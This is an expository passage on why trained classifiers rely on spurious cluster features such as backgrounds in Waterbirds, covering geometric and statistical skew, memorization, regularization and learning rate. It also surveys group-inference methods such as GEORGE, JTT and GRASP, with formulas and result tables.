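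Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate what separate classifiers for the two kinds of example could gain over a single one in a similar model. The gap in worst-case error is

Φ(−μ_c) − Φ(−√(μ_s² + μ_c²)),

where μ_c and μ_s are the strengths of the core and cluster features. For strengths of 1 and 2, it is 14.6 percentage points, since the error falls from 15.9% to 1.3%. But choosing between the two classifiers requires knowing whether an example is aligned or conflicting. If the background is visible, that knowledge gives away the label: a conflicting bird over water is a landbird. The formula is therefore best read as a ceiling on the gain. Garg and colleagues note that the benefit in practice depends on how accurately their method sorts the examples.

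The effect of new proportions on average error does not depend on normal distributions. With α_g and β_g again denoting the shares of group g in source and target, and R_g the average loss of a fixed classifier f in that group,

R_target(f) − R_source(f) = Σ_g (β_g − α_g)·R_g(f).

The formula holds for any number of groups, provided that the distribution within each group stays the same. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, rewrite the sum as a product of three factors:

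R_target(f) − R_source(f) = D · (R_max − R_min) · A.

D is the share of the distribution that moves from some groups to others, calculated as half the sum of the absolute changes |β_g − α_g|. The second factor is the gap between the highest and lowest group loss. A lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if the whole shift goes from groups with the lowest loss to groups with the highest, and negative if the shift is towards groups where the classifier does well. In the example, lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.5 moves 40% of the distribution across a gap of 52 percentage points. Since A = 1, this adds 21 points to the error.

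The same formula gives an upper limit on the increase in average error in Waterbirds. About 45% of the distribution moves between groups from the training set to the test set. The ERM network in the 2019 Waterbirds study misclassified 40% of the examples in its worst group, so the change in proportions could raise its average error by at most 0.45 × 40, or 18 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also show that the gap in the second factor does not shrink as the dependence grows. Suppose a classifier is the rule with the lowest average loss in some fixed set. If ρ rises, aligned examples count for more in that average, so conflicting loss minus aligned loss is at least as large for the new minimizer as for the old one. This holds for any shape of boundary or distribution.

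They illustrate the problem with TabPFN, a network pretrained to classify table rows using labelled examples supplied as context. In a simulation with 90% aligned training examples and equal-sized test groups, its accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but was only about 31% in the worst group. The worst-group accuracy is below chance with two labels, as in the lower rows of the table above, though their simulation may differ from the Gaussian model in other ways.

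### Boundaries that can only tilt

Many classifiers cannot represent a curved boundary. A linear classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has the boundary x₁ = −(w₂/w₁)·x₂. If w₂ is not zero, this line is tilted and never levels off, so the threshold on x₁ moves further for an unusually watery picture than for an ordinary one.

Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical way to choose the weights, compares the distance between the label means with the variation within each label. Since the two features are uncorrelated within a label, each weight is proportional to the feature's difference in means divided by its variance. The cluster feature averages (2ρ − 1)ν among waterbirds and the negative of that among landbirds. Its variance within a label is 1 + 4ρ(1 − ρ)ν², because each label combines two clusters. For σ = 1, the tilt is therefore

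w₂/w₁ = (2ρ − 1)ν / [μ(1 + 4ρ(1 − ρ)ν²)].

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) derives this tilt when both features are equally informative. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent tilt for the max-margin classifier, which draws the line that leaves the widest gap to the training examples. This second result applies to whitened data, which have been transformed so that the features have equal variance and no correlation. It holds in the limit of large samples with more features than examples.

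With μ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and ν = 3, the discriminant's tilt is 0.57. This displaces it by 1.70 at the centre of each cluster, compared with 1.10 for the curved boundary. The discriminant misclassifies about 1% of aligned examples and 73% of conflicting ones, while the curved boundary misclassifies about 2% and 54%. Their average errors on the source differ much less, at 8% and 7%. On a target with ρ = 0.5, the discriminant misclassifies 37% of examples, nine points more than the curved boundary.

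A straight line can do better than this. One that meets the curved boundary at the two cluster centres misclassifies 54% of conflicting examples and 7.6% of all source examples. Fisher's discriminant gives x₂ too much weight because it uses only means and variances, as if x₂ had a single peak within each label. It therefore treats a picture at the centre of the water cluster as evidence of about 30 to 1 for a waterbird, when the true figure is 9 to 1.

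Clearer clusters make the error worse. At ν = 1, the discriminant misclassifies 36% of conflicting examples, almost the same as the curve, but its error rate on them approaches 89% as ν grows without limit. In the same limit, and with unlimited data, logistic regression, which fits its line by minimizing the average loss, approaches the correct displacement of 1.10. The best log-odds are then a weighted sum of x₁ and c, which a linear score can represent.

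With limited data, a fitted boundary can move much further than the best possible boundary does. In their simulation, Holstege and colleagues set ρ to 0.9 but gave the core feature very little noise, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1. For these values, the formula for d gives a displacement of only 0.011, about a hundredth of the distance from the midpoint to either label's mean. They then fitted ordinary logistic regression to 1,000 examples with up to thousands of features, nearly all of them pure noise. The fitted model relied heavily on the cluster feature and did poorly once the dependence was gone.

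## Why trained classifiers rely on the cluster more than they need to

Holstege and colleagues' logistic regression relied on the cluster even though the core feature was precise enough to make the cluster almost useless. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found the same in a similar simulation and looked for the cause. Their core feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 0.15. The cluster feature is +B or −B and matches the label in 90% of examples. Another 1,024 features are pure noise. With these values, the cluster moves the best boundary by only 0.025, and a classifier using the core feature alone would misclassify fewer than one example in ten billion.

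Logistic regression nevertheless put substantial weight on the cluster feature until it had thousands of training examples, and it did much worse on new conflicting examples than on new aligned ones. Fisher's linear discriminant put almost no weight on the cluster feature after as few as 16 examples, so the cause must lie in how training selects among the classifiers that fit the data, not in the data themselves. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

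### Geometric skew

When one straight boundary separates the training examples perfectly, many others usually do too. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps, then slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples. This classifier also has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label. The size of the weights is measured by their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

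Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, start with a case in which this classifier ignores the cluster. The core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the cluster feature is +B or −B, so the training data occupy only four points. With weights w₁ and w₂, the requirements are

- w₁ + w₂B ≥ 1 for aligned examples,
- w₁ − w₂B ≥ 1 for conflicting examples.

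Any nonzero w₂ makes one of the two constraints harder to meet, which forces w₁ up. The smallest weights are therefore w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, no matter how rare the conflicting examples are.

Some examples of a label lie closer to the boundary than others. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to handwritten digits and found that the norm of the weights grew with the number of training examples. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. A small conflicting group would contain few of these, so a classifier using the core feature can fit that group with much smaller weights than it needs for the whole training set. They call this difference geometric skew.

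Suppose, for example, that B = 1, and the hardest aligned examples have a core value of only ±0.2, while the hardest conflicting ones have ±1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs w₁ = 5. With both features, w₁ = 1.67 and w₂ = 0.67 are enough, and the norm falls from 5 to 1.8. The boundary inside each cluster is now 0.4 from the midpoint. The classifier therefore misclassifies new conflicting examples whose core value is on the correct side of 0 but less than 0.4 away from it, which the core feature alone would classify correctly.

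Nagarajan and colleagues turn the argument into bounds. Let r be the norm needed to fit the conflicting examples through the core features, divided by the norm needed to fit all examples that way. For B = 1, the weight on the cluster feature satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 1/25, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the cluster feature then lowers an aligned example's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a score of 1. As ρ approaches 0.5, the two groups become equally large, r approaches 1, and the upper bound on the weight falls towards zero, so the weight does too. Between these cases the bounds are loose. In the small example above, where r is 0.2, they only place the weight between 0.11 and 4.

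The theorem covers tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues designed to be easy. The core features determine the label, their distribution never changes, and these features are independent of the cluster feature within each label. The cluster feature takes only two values in training, and the classifier receives it separately from the core features. These conditions rule out simpler reasons for failure, such as a noisy core feature. When they raised ρ from 0.5 to 1 in training on a digit task of this kind, accuracy still fell steadily on data with the association reversed.

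They also tested neural networks outside the theorem's conditions. In one experiment, they gave most photographs of cats and dogs a bluish tint and the rest a greenish one. They assigned the tints regardless of the animal, so counts of cats and dogs under each tint would show no dependence between tint and label. A ResNet's accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when every test image was greenish. They attribute the drop to an association between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

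### Statistical skew

Training can also produce a classifier that relies on the cluster on the four points, where the max-margin classifier ignores it, because gradient descent has to stop before it reaches the max-margin classifier. At the first step, all examples have about the same loss, so each pushes the core weight up by the same amount. Aligned examples push the cluster weight up and conflicting ones push it down, for a net push of (2ρ − 1)B. At ρ = 0.9 and B = 1, the cluster weight therefore grows 0.8 times as fast as the core weight.

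Later steps correct this very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues analyse the exponential loss, e^(−score), where the score counts as positive if it favours the correct label. For B = 1, the cluster weight stops changing once the two kinds of example balance:

ρ·e^(−w₂) = (1 − ρ)·e^(w₂), which gives w₂ = logit(ρ)/2.

At ρ = 0.9 this is 1.10. The core weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of the training time t (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), because the gradient shrinks as the scores rise. The boundary displacement, w₂/w₁, is therefore roughly logit(ρ)/(2 ln t). It falls to 0.1 after about 100,000 units of training time and to 0.05 after about six billion. At a learning rate of 0.001, reaching 0.1 takes about 100 million steps.

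Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for every easy task without geometric skew. The cluster's share of the score declines as 1/ln t times a factor that is zero at ρ = 0.5 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. They call this statistical skew because it depends on how many examples each group has.

One experiment isolated the effect of imbalance in neural networks by using two copies of a set of images, with an added cluster feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. The aligned copy was then duplicated until aligned images outnumbered conflicting ones by ten to one. Duplicates leave the positions of the examples unchanged, so they add no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cluster feature than networks trained on the balanced set, both on digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of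 small photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 set contained only about 5,000 distinct images, so accuracy on it was low throughout.

### Overparameterization and memorized examples

In their 2020 study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CelebA, weighting the loss so that each group had equal influence. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group. Overparameterized networks, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example, misclassified more than 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for overparameterized models. Without the group weights, worst-group error was high at every size.

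One explanation is that training favours the classifier that memorizes the fewest examples. Memorizing an example means fitting it using features peculiar to it, such as noise, which don't help with any other example. A classifier that relies on the cluster only has to memorize the conflicting examples. One that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorize every example that the noise has pushed to the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and these make up a constant fraction of the training set. If conflicting examples are rare, relying on the cluster means memorizing fewer examples, which takes smaller weights.

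Spare parameters can severely increase a classifier's worst-group error. In one setting where at most about one training example in 2,000 conflicts with its cluster, a sufficiently overparameterized max-margin classifier provably has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a model trained with group weights and no spare noise features provably stays below one quarter. In the accompanying simulations, spare parameters did no harm when the groups were balanced or when the cluster feature was much less informative than the core feature.

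Memorization can also explain the reliance on the cluster in the setting of Li and colleagues, where the core feature is nearly perfect. Each of their 1,024 noise features has a variance of 0.36, so an example's noise vector has a squared length of about 369. Raising one example's score by 1 through its own noise adds only about 1/369 to the squared norm of the weights, whereas a core weight of 1 adds 1. With 100 training examples, memorizing them all adds less to the squared norm than learning the core feature fully.

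The max-margin classifier uses a mixture of the core feature, the cluster and memorization. For 100 examples and B = 1, a rough calculation gives a core weight of 0.19 and a cluster weight of 0.14. The boundary moves by about 0.7, nearly thirty times the best displacement. On new data, the noise weights add random errors, and the classifier gets roughly 7% of aligned and 40% of conflicting examples wrong, or 10% overall. If it could not use the cluster, its overall error would be nearly 20%. Li and colleagues likewise observed that logistic regression was accurate on the source only because it used the cluster.

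*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that classifiers learn shortcuts even without overparameterization, because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, favors large margins. In its experiment with a linear model, the core feature determined the label, so the cluster added no information. The trained model still used the cluster for examples where it agreed with the label, and overfitted the examples where it didn't. The training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so training had not become stuck at a poor solution.

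### Simplicity and regularization

Another explanation depends on how easy the cluster feature is to learn. *Complexity Matters* reports that networks learn core features more slowly when the cluster feature is simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Murali, Puli and colleagues also stress in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics* that not every spurious correlation becomes a shortcut. This explanation requires a definition of "simple", however, and for images it isn't obvious what makes one pattern simpler than another.

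Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study reliance on the cluster in linear regression. The label is a number that depends only on the core features x, plus noise, while the cluster features v are correlated with x. To measure this reliance, they replace an example's core features with those of an unrelated example, keep v, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For example, if a boat is replaced with a truck but the sea behind it stays, and the output still leans towards "boat", the sea must be responsible.

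The analysis uses ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the squared norm of the weights. If λ is zero and there are more examples than features, the expected reliance on the cluster is zero, because ordinary least squares recovers the true weights apart from errors that come from label noise and are unrelated to the cluster. A positive λ penalizes large weights, which shifts some of the weight from the core features to cluster features that correlate with them.

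The case of one core and one cluster feature, both ±1, shows what determines the size of this shift. With a great deal of data, the ratio of cluster weight to core weight is

w_v/w_x = αλ/(λ + 1 − α²), where α = 2ρ − 1 is the correlation between the two.

The term 1 − α² is a simple case of the Schur complement,

Σ_vv − Σ_vx·Σ_xx⁻¹·Σ_xv,

where each Σ is a matrix of covariances between the features in its subscript. For normally distributed data, the Schur complement is the variation that remains in the cluster features once the core features are known. It is 0.36 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.04 at ρ = 0.99. With λ = 0.1, the ratio of the weights is 0.17 in the first case and 0.70 in the second. When little independent variation remains, the data can hardly distinguish the two features, and the penalty decides how the model divides the weight between them.

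Bombari and Mondelli define simplicity using the largest eigenvalue of Σ_vv, which is the variance of the cluster features along the direction in which they vary most. The sea changes many pixels together, so a few directions account for most of the variation in the background. Even a small weight along such a direction has a large effect on the output, and the penalty does little to discourage small weights. In the example with two features, multiplying the cluster feature by 3 raises its variance from 1 to 9. At ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the cluster feature's contribution to the score then rises from 0.59 to 1.70 times that of the core feature, and every conflicting example is misclassified.

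They tested this on boats and trucks from CIFAR-10 by partly whitening the backgrounds, which spreads the variation more evenly over all directions. As the largest eigenvalue fell, the classifier relied less on the background, but its test loss on the source distribution rose. They also prove that, with enough examples and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the λ with the lowest source loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still increasing. Tuning λ on source data therefore selects a model that uses the cluster.

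Their measure of reliance falls to zero again for very large λ, because the penalty shrinks the whole output. This doesn't help a classifier, whose decision depends only on the sign of the score. As λ grows in the two-feature example, the ratio of the weights approaches α, which is 0.8 at ρ = 0.9.

Bombari and Mondelli link these results to overparameterization using a model that passes the input through many random nonlinear features and fits only the last layer. With no explicit penalty, the model's outputs approach those of linear regression with a positive λ. Memorization has the same effect in the 100-example calculation above, where the noise features act like a ridge penalty of 369/100, or about 3.7, and the formula for the ratio again gives 0.73.

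### Learning rate

The learning rate, the size of each training step, also affects how much a network relies on the cluster. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained several kinds of network on data in which 2.5% or 10% of the examples had labels that conflicted with their cluster, usually until the network fitted every training example. Networks trained with higher learning rates did better on test data without the association and relied more on core features. The effect also appeared on CelebA and Waterbirds, with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

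Barsbey and colleagues argue that large training steps reduce reliance on the cluster by making the network's mistakes more confident. Early in training, a network tends to follow the cluster, so it gets aligned examples right and conflicting ones wrong. Large steps make the scores grow quickly, which increases the loss on those mistakes. Suppose 2.5% of the examples conflict and every score has size k. With the logistic loss, conflicting examples account for about 10% of the total loss at k = 1 and 95% at k = 5. The effect is like giving the conflicting examples more weight, and the network comes to rely less on the cluster. With small steps, they argue, a network can keep using the cluster while it memorizes the conflicting examples.

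Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that conflicting examples reached during training. This is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it, since changing the learning rate changes other things too. The learning rate can also be raised only so far before training diverges, and they excluded rates that high. They describe their explanation as far from complete.

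### Scarce labels

When a class has few examples, a feature can be associated with it in the sample purely by chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature with two equally likely values and no relation to the label. The probability that it takes the same value in all n examples of the rarer label is 2^(1−n). For ten examples this is 1 in 512, so among 1,000 such independent features, about two would look as if they defined the class.

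Examples of the common label can show that a feature's link to the rarer label is a coincidence, because about half of them will also have the feature. They help less when the feature is rare among them, as a copyright tag might be.

Hackstein and Bender also tested a real association, using tissue slides from Camelyon17, a data set collected at several hospitals. They took 100 slides with the rarer label and arranged for a hospital marker to occur in 90% of them, but in only 10% of the slides with the common label. Average accuracy over the four groups was lowest when both labels had the same number of slides. It rose as they added slides with the common label, then fell again when these outnumbered the slides with the rarer label by 30 to 1.

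Adding examples of both labels helped more than adding only common ones. A classifier trained with balanced batches to detect smiles in CelebA faces had an F1 score of 77.6% with 100 rare and 1,000 common examples. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected.) Tripling only the common examples raised the score to 81.3%, while doubling both kinds raised it to 85.0%.

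### Generative classifiers

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of the label given the input. A generative classifier learns how inputs with each label are distributed, p(x|y), and then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. Li and colleagues argue that a discriminative model can fit aligned examples using the cluster, after which those examples contribute almost nothing to further training, whereas a generative model has to account for the whole input, including the core features.

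For images, they trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and chose the label for which the model removed it best. For text, they trained language models that received the label as the first token. The table compares these with ordinary training, and its fourth column gives the best result among three other discriminative methods. None of the methods used group labels. "Shifted accuracy" means accuracy in the worst group, except for Camelyon17, where it means accuracy at a new hospital. FMoW contains satellite images, and its test combines a later period with the worst region. CivilComments contains online comments, which the classifier labels as toxic or non-toxic.

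| Data set | ERM, source accuracy | ERM, shifted accuracy | Best other discriminative method, shifted accuracy | Generative, source accuracy | Generative, shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
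| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers had the highest shifted accuracy on all five data sets, but by varying margins. On CelebA, they led the best discriminative method by half a point, which is far too small to mean much in a group of 180 test faces. On CivilComments, the gain in the worst group came with a loss of almost 11 points on source data.

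The lead on Waterbirds is large partly because Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch. ERM reached only 32% there, compared with about 60% for the pretrained network in the 2019 study. Their diffusion models did use a pretrained encoder to compress the images. When they replaced it with a simple encoder fitted to each data set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 61.7%, although accuracy at the new hospital rose to 93.8%. Diffusion classifiers are also slow because they process each image many times for every label, and Li and colleagues call the amount of computation impractical for now.

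Generative classifiers can also rely too much on the cluster. With unlimited data, Fisher's discriminant, the generative method in the toy setting, displaces the boundary by 0.05 when the core feature has a standard deviation of 0.15. That is twice the best displacement, but it is harmless because the core feature is so precise. At a standard deviation of 0.6, the displacement is 0.80 instead of the best 0.40, and the error on conflicting examples is 37% instead of 16%. Li and colleagues saw the same reversal in their simulations, where logistic regression did better than Fisher's discriminant on both source and shifted data at a standard deviation of 0.6.

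### Where the explanations conflict

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, but they make different predictions about what would reduce reliance on the cluster.

| Explanation | What should reduce reliance on the cluster |
|---|---|
| Geometric skew | Conflicting examples that include as many hard cases as the aligned ones |
| Statistical skew | Equal numbers in each group, even if some examples are duplicates, or much longer training |
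| Memorization | Fewer spare parameters, provided that the groups have equal weight in the loss |
| Simplicity | A cluster feature that is harder to learn, at the same ρ |
| Implicit ridge penalty | A model whose structure implies a weaker penalty |

The duplication experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues separates the effect of statistical skew from those of geometric skew and memorization. Copying aligned images changes neither the max-margin classifier nor the number of distinct images to memorize, so only the course of training can explain why the networks became more vulnerable. Their digit experiment used the max-margin classifier itself, which gradient descent only approaches, so unfinished training cannot explain its result.

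Experiments on model size give less consistent results. Sagawa and colleagues found that extra parameters did harm when the groups were weighted equally, but that without this weighting even small models failed. This fits the view that ordinary training already favors using the cluster, and that extra parameters mainly remove the protection that weighting would give. A later section explains why weighting fails in models that fit every example. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds than smaller ones. They also found that the training objective made a large difference between two text models with the same architecture and number of parameters. On CivilComments, the discriminative model reached 35.7% accuracy in the worst group and the generative model reached 61.4%.

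Their matched comparison also tests whether generative training helps simply by teaching better features. When they trained the discriminative model to predict the text as well as the label, its worst-group accuracy stayed at about 35%. Accuracy improved only when the model had to predict the text from the label.

The effect of regularization depends on the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues gave the groups equal weight in the loss and found that a stronger penalty on the parameters of an overparameterized model improved worst-group accuracy. A strong penalty stops the model from fitting every example, so the group weights continue to affect what it learns. Bombari and Mondelli minimized the unweighted average loss, which the cluster helps to reduce, and showed that raising the penalty from zero increases reliance on the cluster.

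Their results also suggest that an overparameterized network would still rely on the cluster if the explicit penalty were set to zero, because an implicit penalty remains. They compared two versions of the random-feature model that differed in the nonlinear function applied to each feature. With no explicit penalty, one version had an implicit penalty of about 0.05 and relied on the cluster, while the other had an implicit penalty of about 0.005 and hardly relied on it. This difference could not have been predicted from the number of parameters.

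The learning-rate results are hard to reconcile with any account that considers only the final max-margin classifier. The proof of statistical skew doesn't cover them either, because it treats training as continuous, so step size affects only the speed of training. Barsbey and colleagues still found differences between networks that had mostly reached perfect training accuracy, which suggests that large steps lead to a different solution.

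Simplicity is the hardest explanation to isolate. Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds while keeping ρ the same, and this reduced the harm, as the simplicity explanation predicts. But a noisier background also separates the clusters less clearly, so the cluster is less useful for a large margin, and a classifier relying on it would have to memorize more examples. The max-margin and memorization explanations therefore predict the same improvement.

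## Finding hidden clusters in the training data

Most remedies require knowing which training examples go against the association between cluster and label. If nobody recorded the clusters, an engineer has to guess them, which researchers call group inference. The labels are known, so the task is to split the examples of each label by cluster. Methods use the network's internal features, its mistakes, or an example's position relative to the rest of its class.

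### Clusters of learned features

Before its last layer computes a score, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. Nobody trains a bird classifier to record the background, but if it uses the background as a shortcut, its features must carry some trace of it. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, built a method called GEORGE on this idea. It has five steps:

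1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary labels.
2. Take the features from the layer before the last and compress them to a few dimensions with UMAP, a technique that keeps neighbouring points close together.
3. Cluster the compressed features separately within each label. A score for how well the clusters separate determines their number.
4. Treat the clusters as groups and train a new network with group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst group and which a later section explains.
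5. Keep the version of the new network that does best in its worst cluster on validation data.

Standard clustering methods such as k-means often missed small clusters in step 3, even well-separated ones. The classifier often fails on small clusters, so GEORGE first splits the data into too many clusters and then filters out those that look like artefacts.

Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect some separation between the groups' features. If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water had the same distribution of features, the last layer would misclassify the same share of both, so a gap in accuracy implies that the features differ. This guarantee is weak and falls far short of two clean clusters. A gap of 40 percentage points implies only that, for some region of feature space, the fraction of one group that falls inside it is at least 40 points higher than the fraction of the other.

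Their theorem assumes much more. Each group has its own normal distribution in some feature space, the engineer has access to that space, and the loss and the classifier change smoothly with their inputs. The engineer then doesn't need to know the group of any single example. Giving each example with label y the weight

w(x,c) = p(x|y,c) / p(x|y)

makes the average weighted loss an unbiased estimate of the loss in cluster c. Minimizing the largest of these estimates gives a worst-group loss that exceeds the best possible one by roughly 1/√n, the same rate as with true group labels. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the distributions this accurately is difficult in practice. Their experiments also differ from the theorem, because they use the features of an ERM network and assign each example to exactly one cluster.

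GEORGE was tested on four data sets, using no group labels in training or validation. The task in U-MNIST is to decide whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and the training set lacks 95% of the 8s. ISIC contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, and 48% of the benign ones show a coloured patch. Results for ISIC are given as AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The Waterbirds figure for true groups is the one Garg and colleagues quote.

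| Data set | Measure | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| U-MNIST | Worst-group accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| ISIC | AUROC without patches | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ISIC | AUROC on lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

On ISIC, inspecting the clusters was useful even though training on them didn't help. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE split the benign images without a patch into further clusters. In one of these, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. A clinic that relied on the ERM network's overall AUROC of 0.957 would overestimate how well the network handles difficult lesions. On Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy in its worst cluster was 76.8%. This overestimates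 the true worst-group accuracy of 63.3%, but by less than the average accuracy of 97.3% does.

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, also cluster features within each label, but use the clusters to generate new images. They take the features from CLIP and use a clustering algorithm that determines the number of clusters, which can run into the hundreds. They assign each cluster an artificial word and fine-tune Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on prompts that combine the label's name with that word. They then generate as many images as the training set contains, favouring rare clusters, and train a classifier with ERM on the real and generated images together. Finally, they merge near-duplicate clusters, generate a small set with the same number of images from each cluster, and refit only the classifier's last layer on it.

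Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA. The last step, refitting the last layer on the small generated set, contributed most. Applied to an ordinary ERM network, it gave up to 88.6% and 82.6%, while the extra training images alone gave 77.5% and 49.8%. The size of the generated set also matters. With 8 images per cluster instead of 12, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.1%. An engineer without group labels cannot directly tell which size is better.

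### Errors and gradients

If a network classifies by background, its mistakes show which examples have backgrounds that conflict with their labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network with ERM, stops early, and then trains a second network with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Stopping early is necessary because a fully trained network may make no mistakes on its training set, as in the 2019 Waterbirds experiment.

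Garg and colleagues calculate how informative the mistakes are. Suppose the early network predicts the label that goes with the cluster for all but a share ε of examples, and this share is the same in aligned and conflicting groups. The share of conflicting examples among its mistakes is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, conflicting examples make up 72% of the first network's mistakes, compared with 5% of the whole training set. Their share drops to 50% at ε = 0.05 and 32% at ε = 0.1, as the network departs from the shortcut more often. Wrong labels also lower the share. If the network follows the background perfectly but 2% of the labels are wrong, 28% of its apparent mistakes are mislabelled aligned examples, and JTT would give these extra weight when training the second network.

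Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, try to separate these outliers from real groups. Their method, GRASP, describes each example by its gradient, the direction and amount by which it would change the network's parameters. For logistic regression, the gradient is

(p − y) · (x, 1),

where p is the predicted probability of label 1, y is the actual label (0 or 1), and x is the list of features. For a landbird (label 0) on land with p = 0.02, the gradient is the features shrunk to 2% of their size. For a landbird on water with p = 0.9, they keep 90%. Examples that the classifier gets right therefore gather near zero, and those it gets wrong stay spread out according to their features. GRASP then applies DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and marks isolated points as outliers. Zeng and colleagues discard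 the outliers and train with Group DRO on the remaining clusters.

Zeng and colleagues score the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when a partition matches the true groups and about 0 when it agrees no better than chance. On Waterbirds, GRASP scored 0.75 and GEORGE 0.28. GRASP's score didn't change after they flipped 2% of the labels and distorted another 3% of the images. On the clean data, however, GRASP's worst-group accuracy was 68.5%, below GEORGE's 75.2% but above ERM's 60.8%. One likely reason GRASP trailed GEORGE despite its higher score is that the index counts pairs of images, so the 56 waterbirds on land barely affect it. The accuracies for the corrupted version of Waterbirds are hard to use because they are identical to the CivilComments figures for both methods, which looks like a copying error.

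Garg and colleagues use a classifier's errors to grow it into a neural classification tree. The network starts with one output per label. After a first round of training, examples that it classifies correctly go to an "easy" branch of their label and the others go to a "hard" branch. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the label, and can repeat the split once more. For a new image, it picks the branch with the highest score and outputs that branch's label. The method decides when to stop splitting by estimating worst-group accuracy from the branches, so it needs no group labels.

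On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch received 82% of the landbirds on water, and the easy branch received 92% of the landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds, 86.1% on CelebA and 93.7% on U-MNIST. The U-MNIST result was no better than ERM, perhaps because the missing 8s are not a shortcut of the same kind. Garg and colleagues state the main condition, which is that the conflicting examples must be hard to learn. Otherwise the network will classify them correctly, and the split will miss them.

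### Distance from the class centre

A strong shortcut also scatters the examples of a class. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, derive when this scatter reveals the clusters. Let the core feature equal the label, +1 or −1, and let the cluster feature be +B or −B, matching the label with probability ρ. The centre of the positive class is then at

((2ρ − 1)B, 1),

with the cluster feature first, and the centre of the negative class is at the opposite point. An aligned positive example, at (B, 1), is always closer to its own centre. A conflicting one, at (−B, 1), is closer to the wrong centre if

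(2ρ − 1)B² > 1.

At ρ = 0.95, B only has to exceed 1.05, so a cluster feature slightly stronger than the core feature is enough, but B has to exceed 2.24 at ρ = 0.6. The signal is therefore weakest when the dependence is weak, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. They also assume that the core feature has no noise, whereas in real data an aligned example with an ambiguous bird could end up on the wrong side too.

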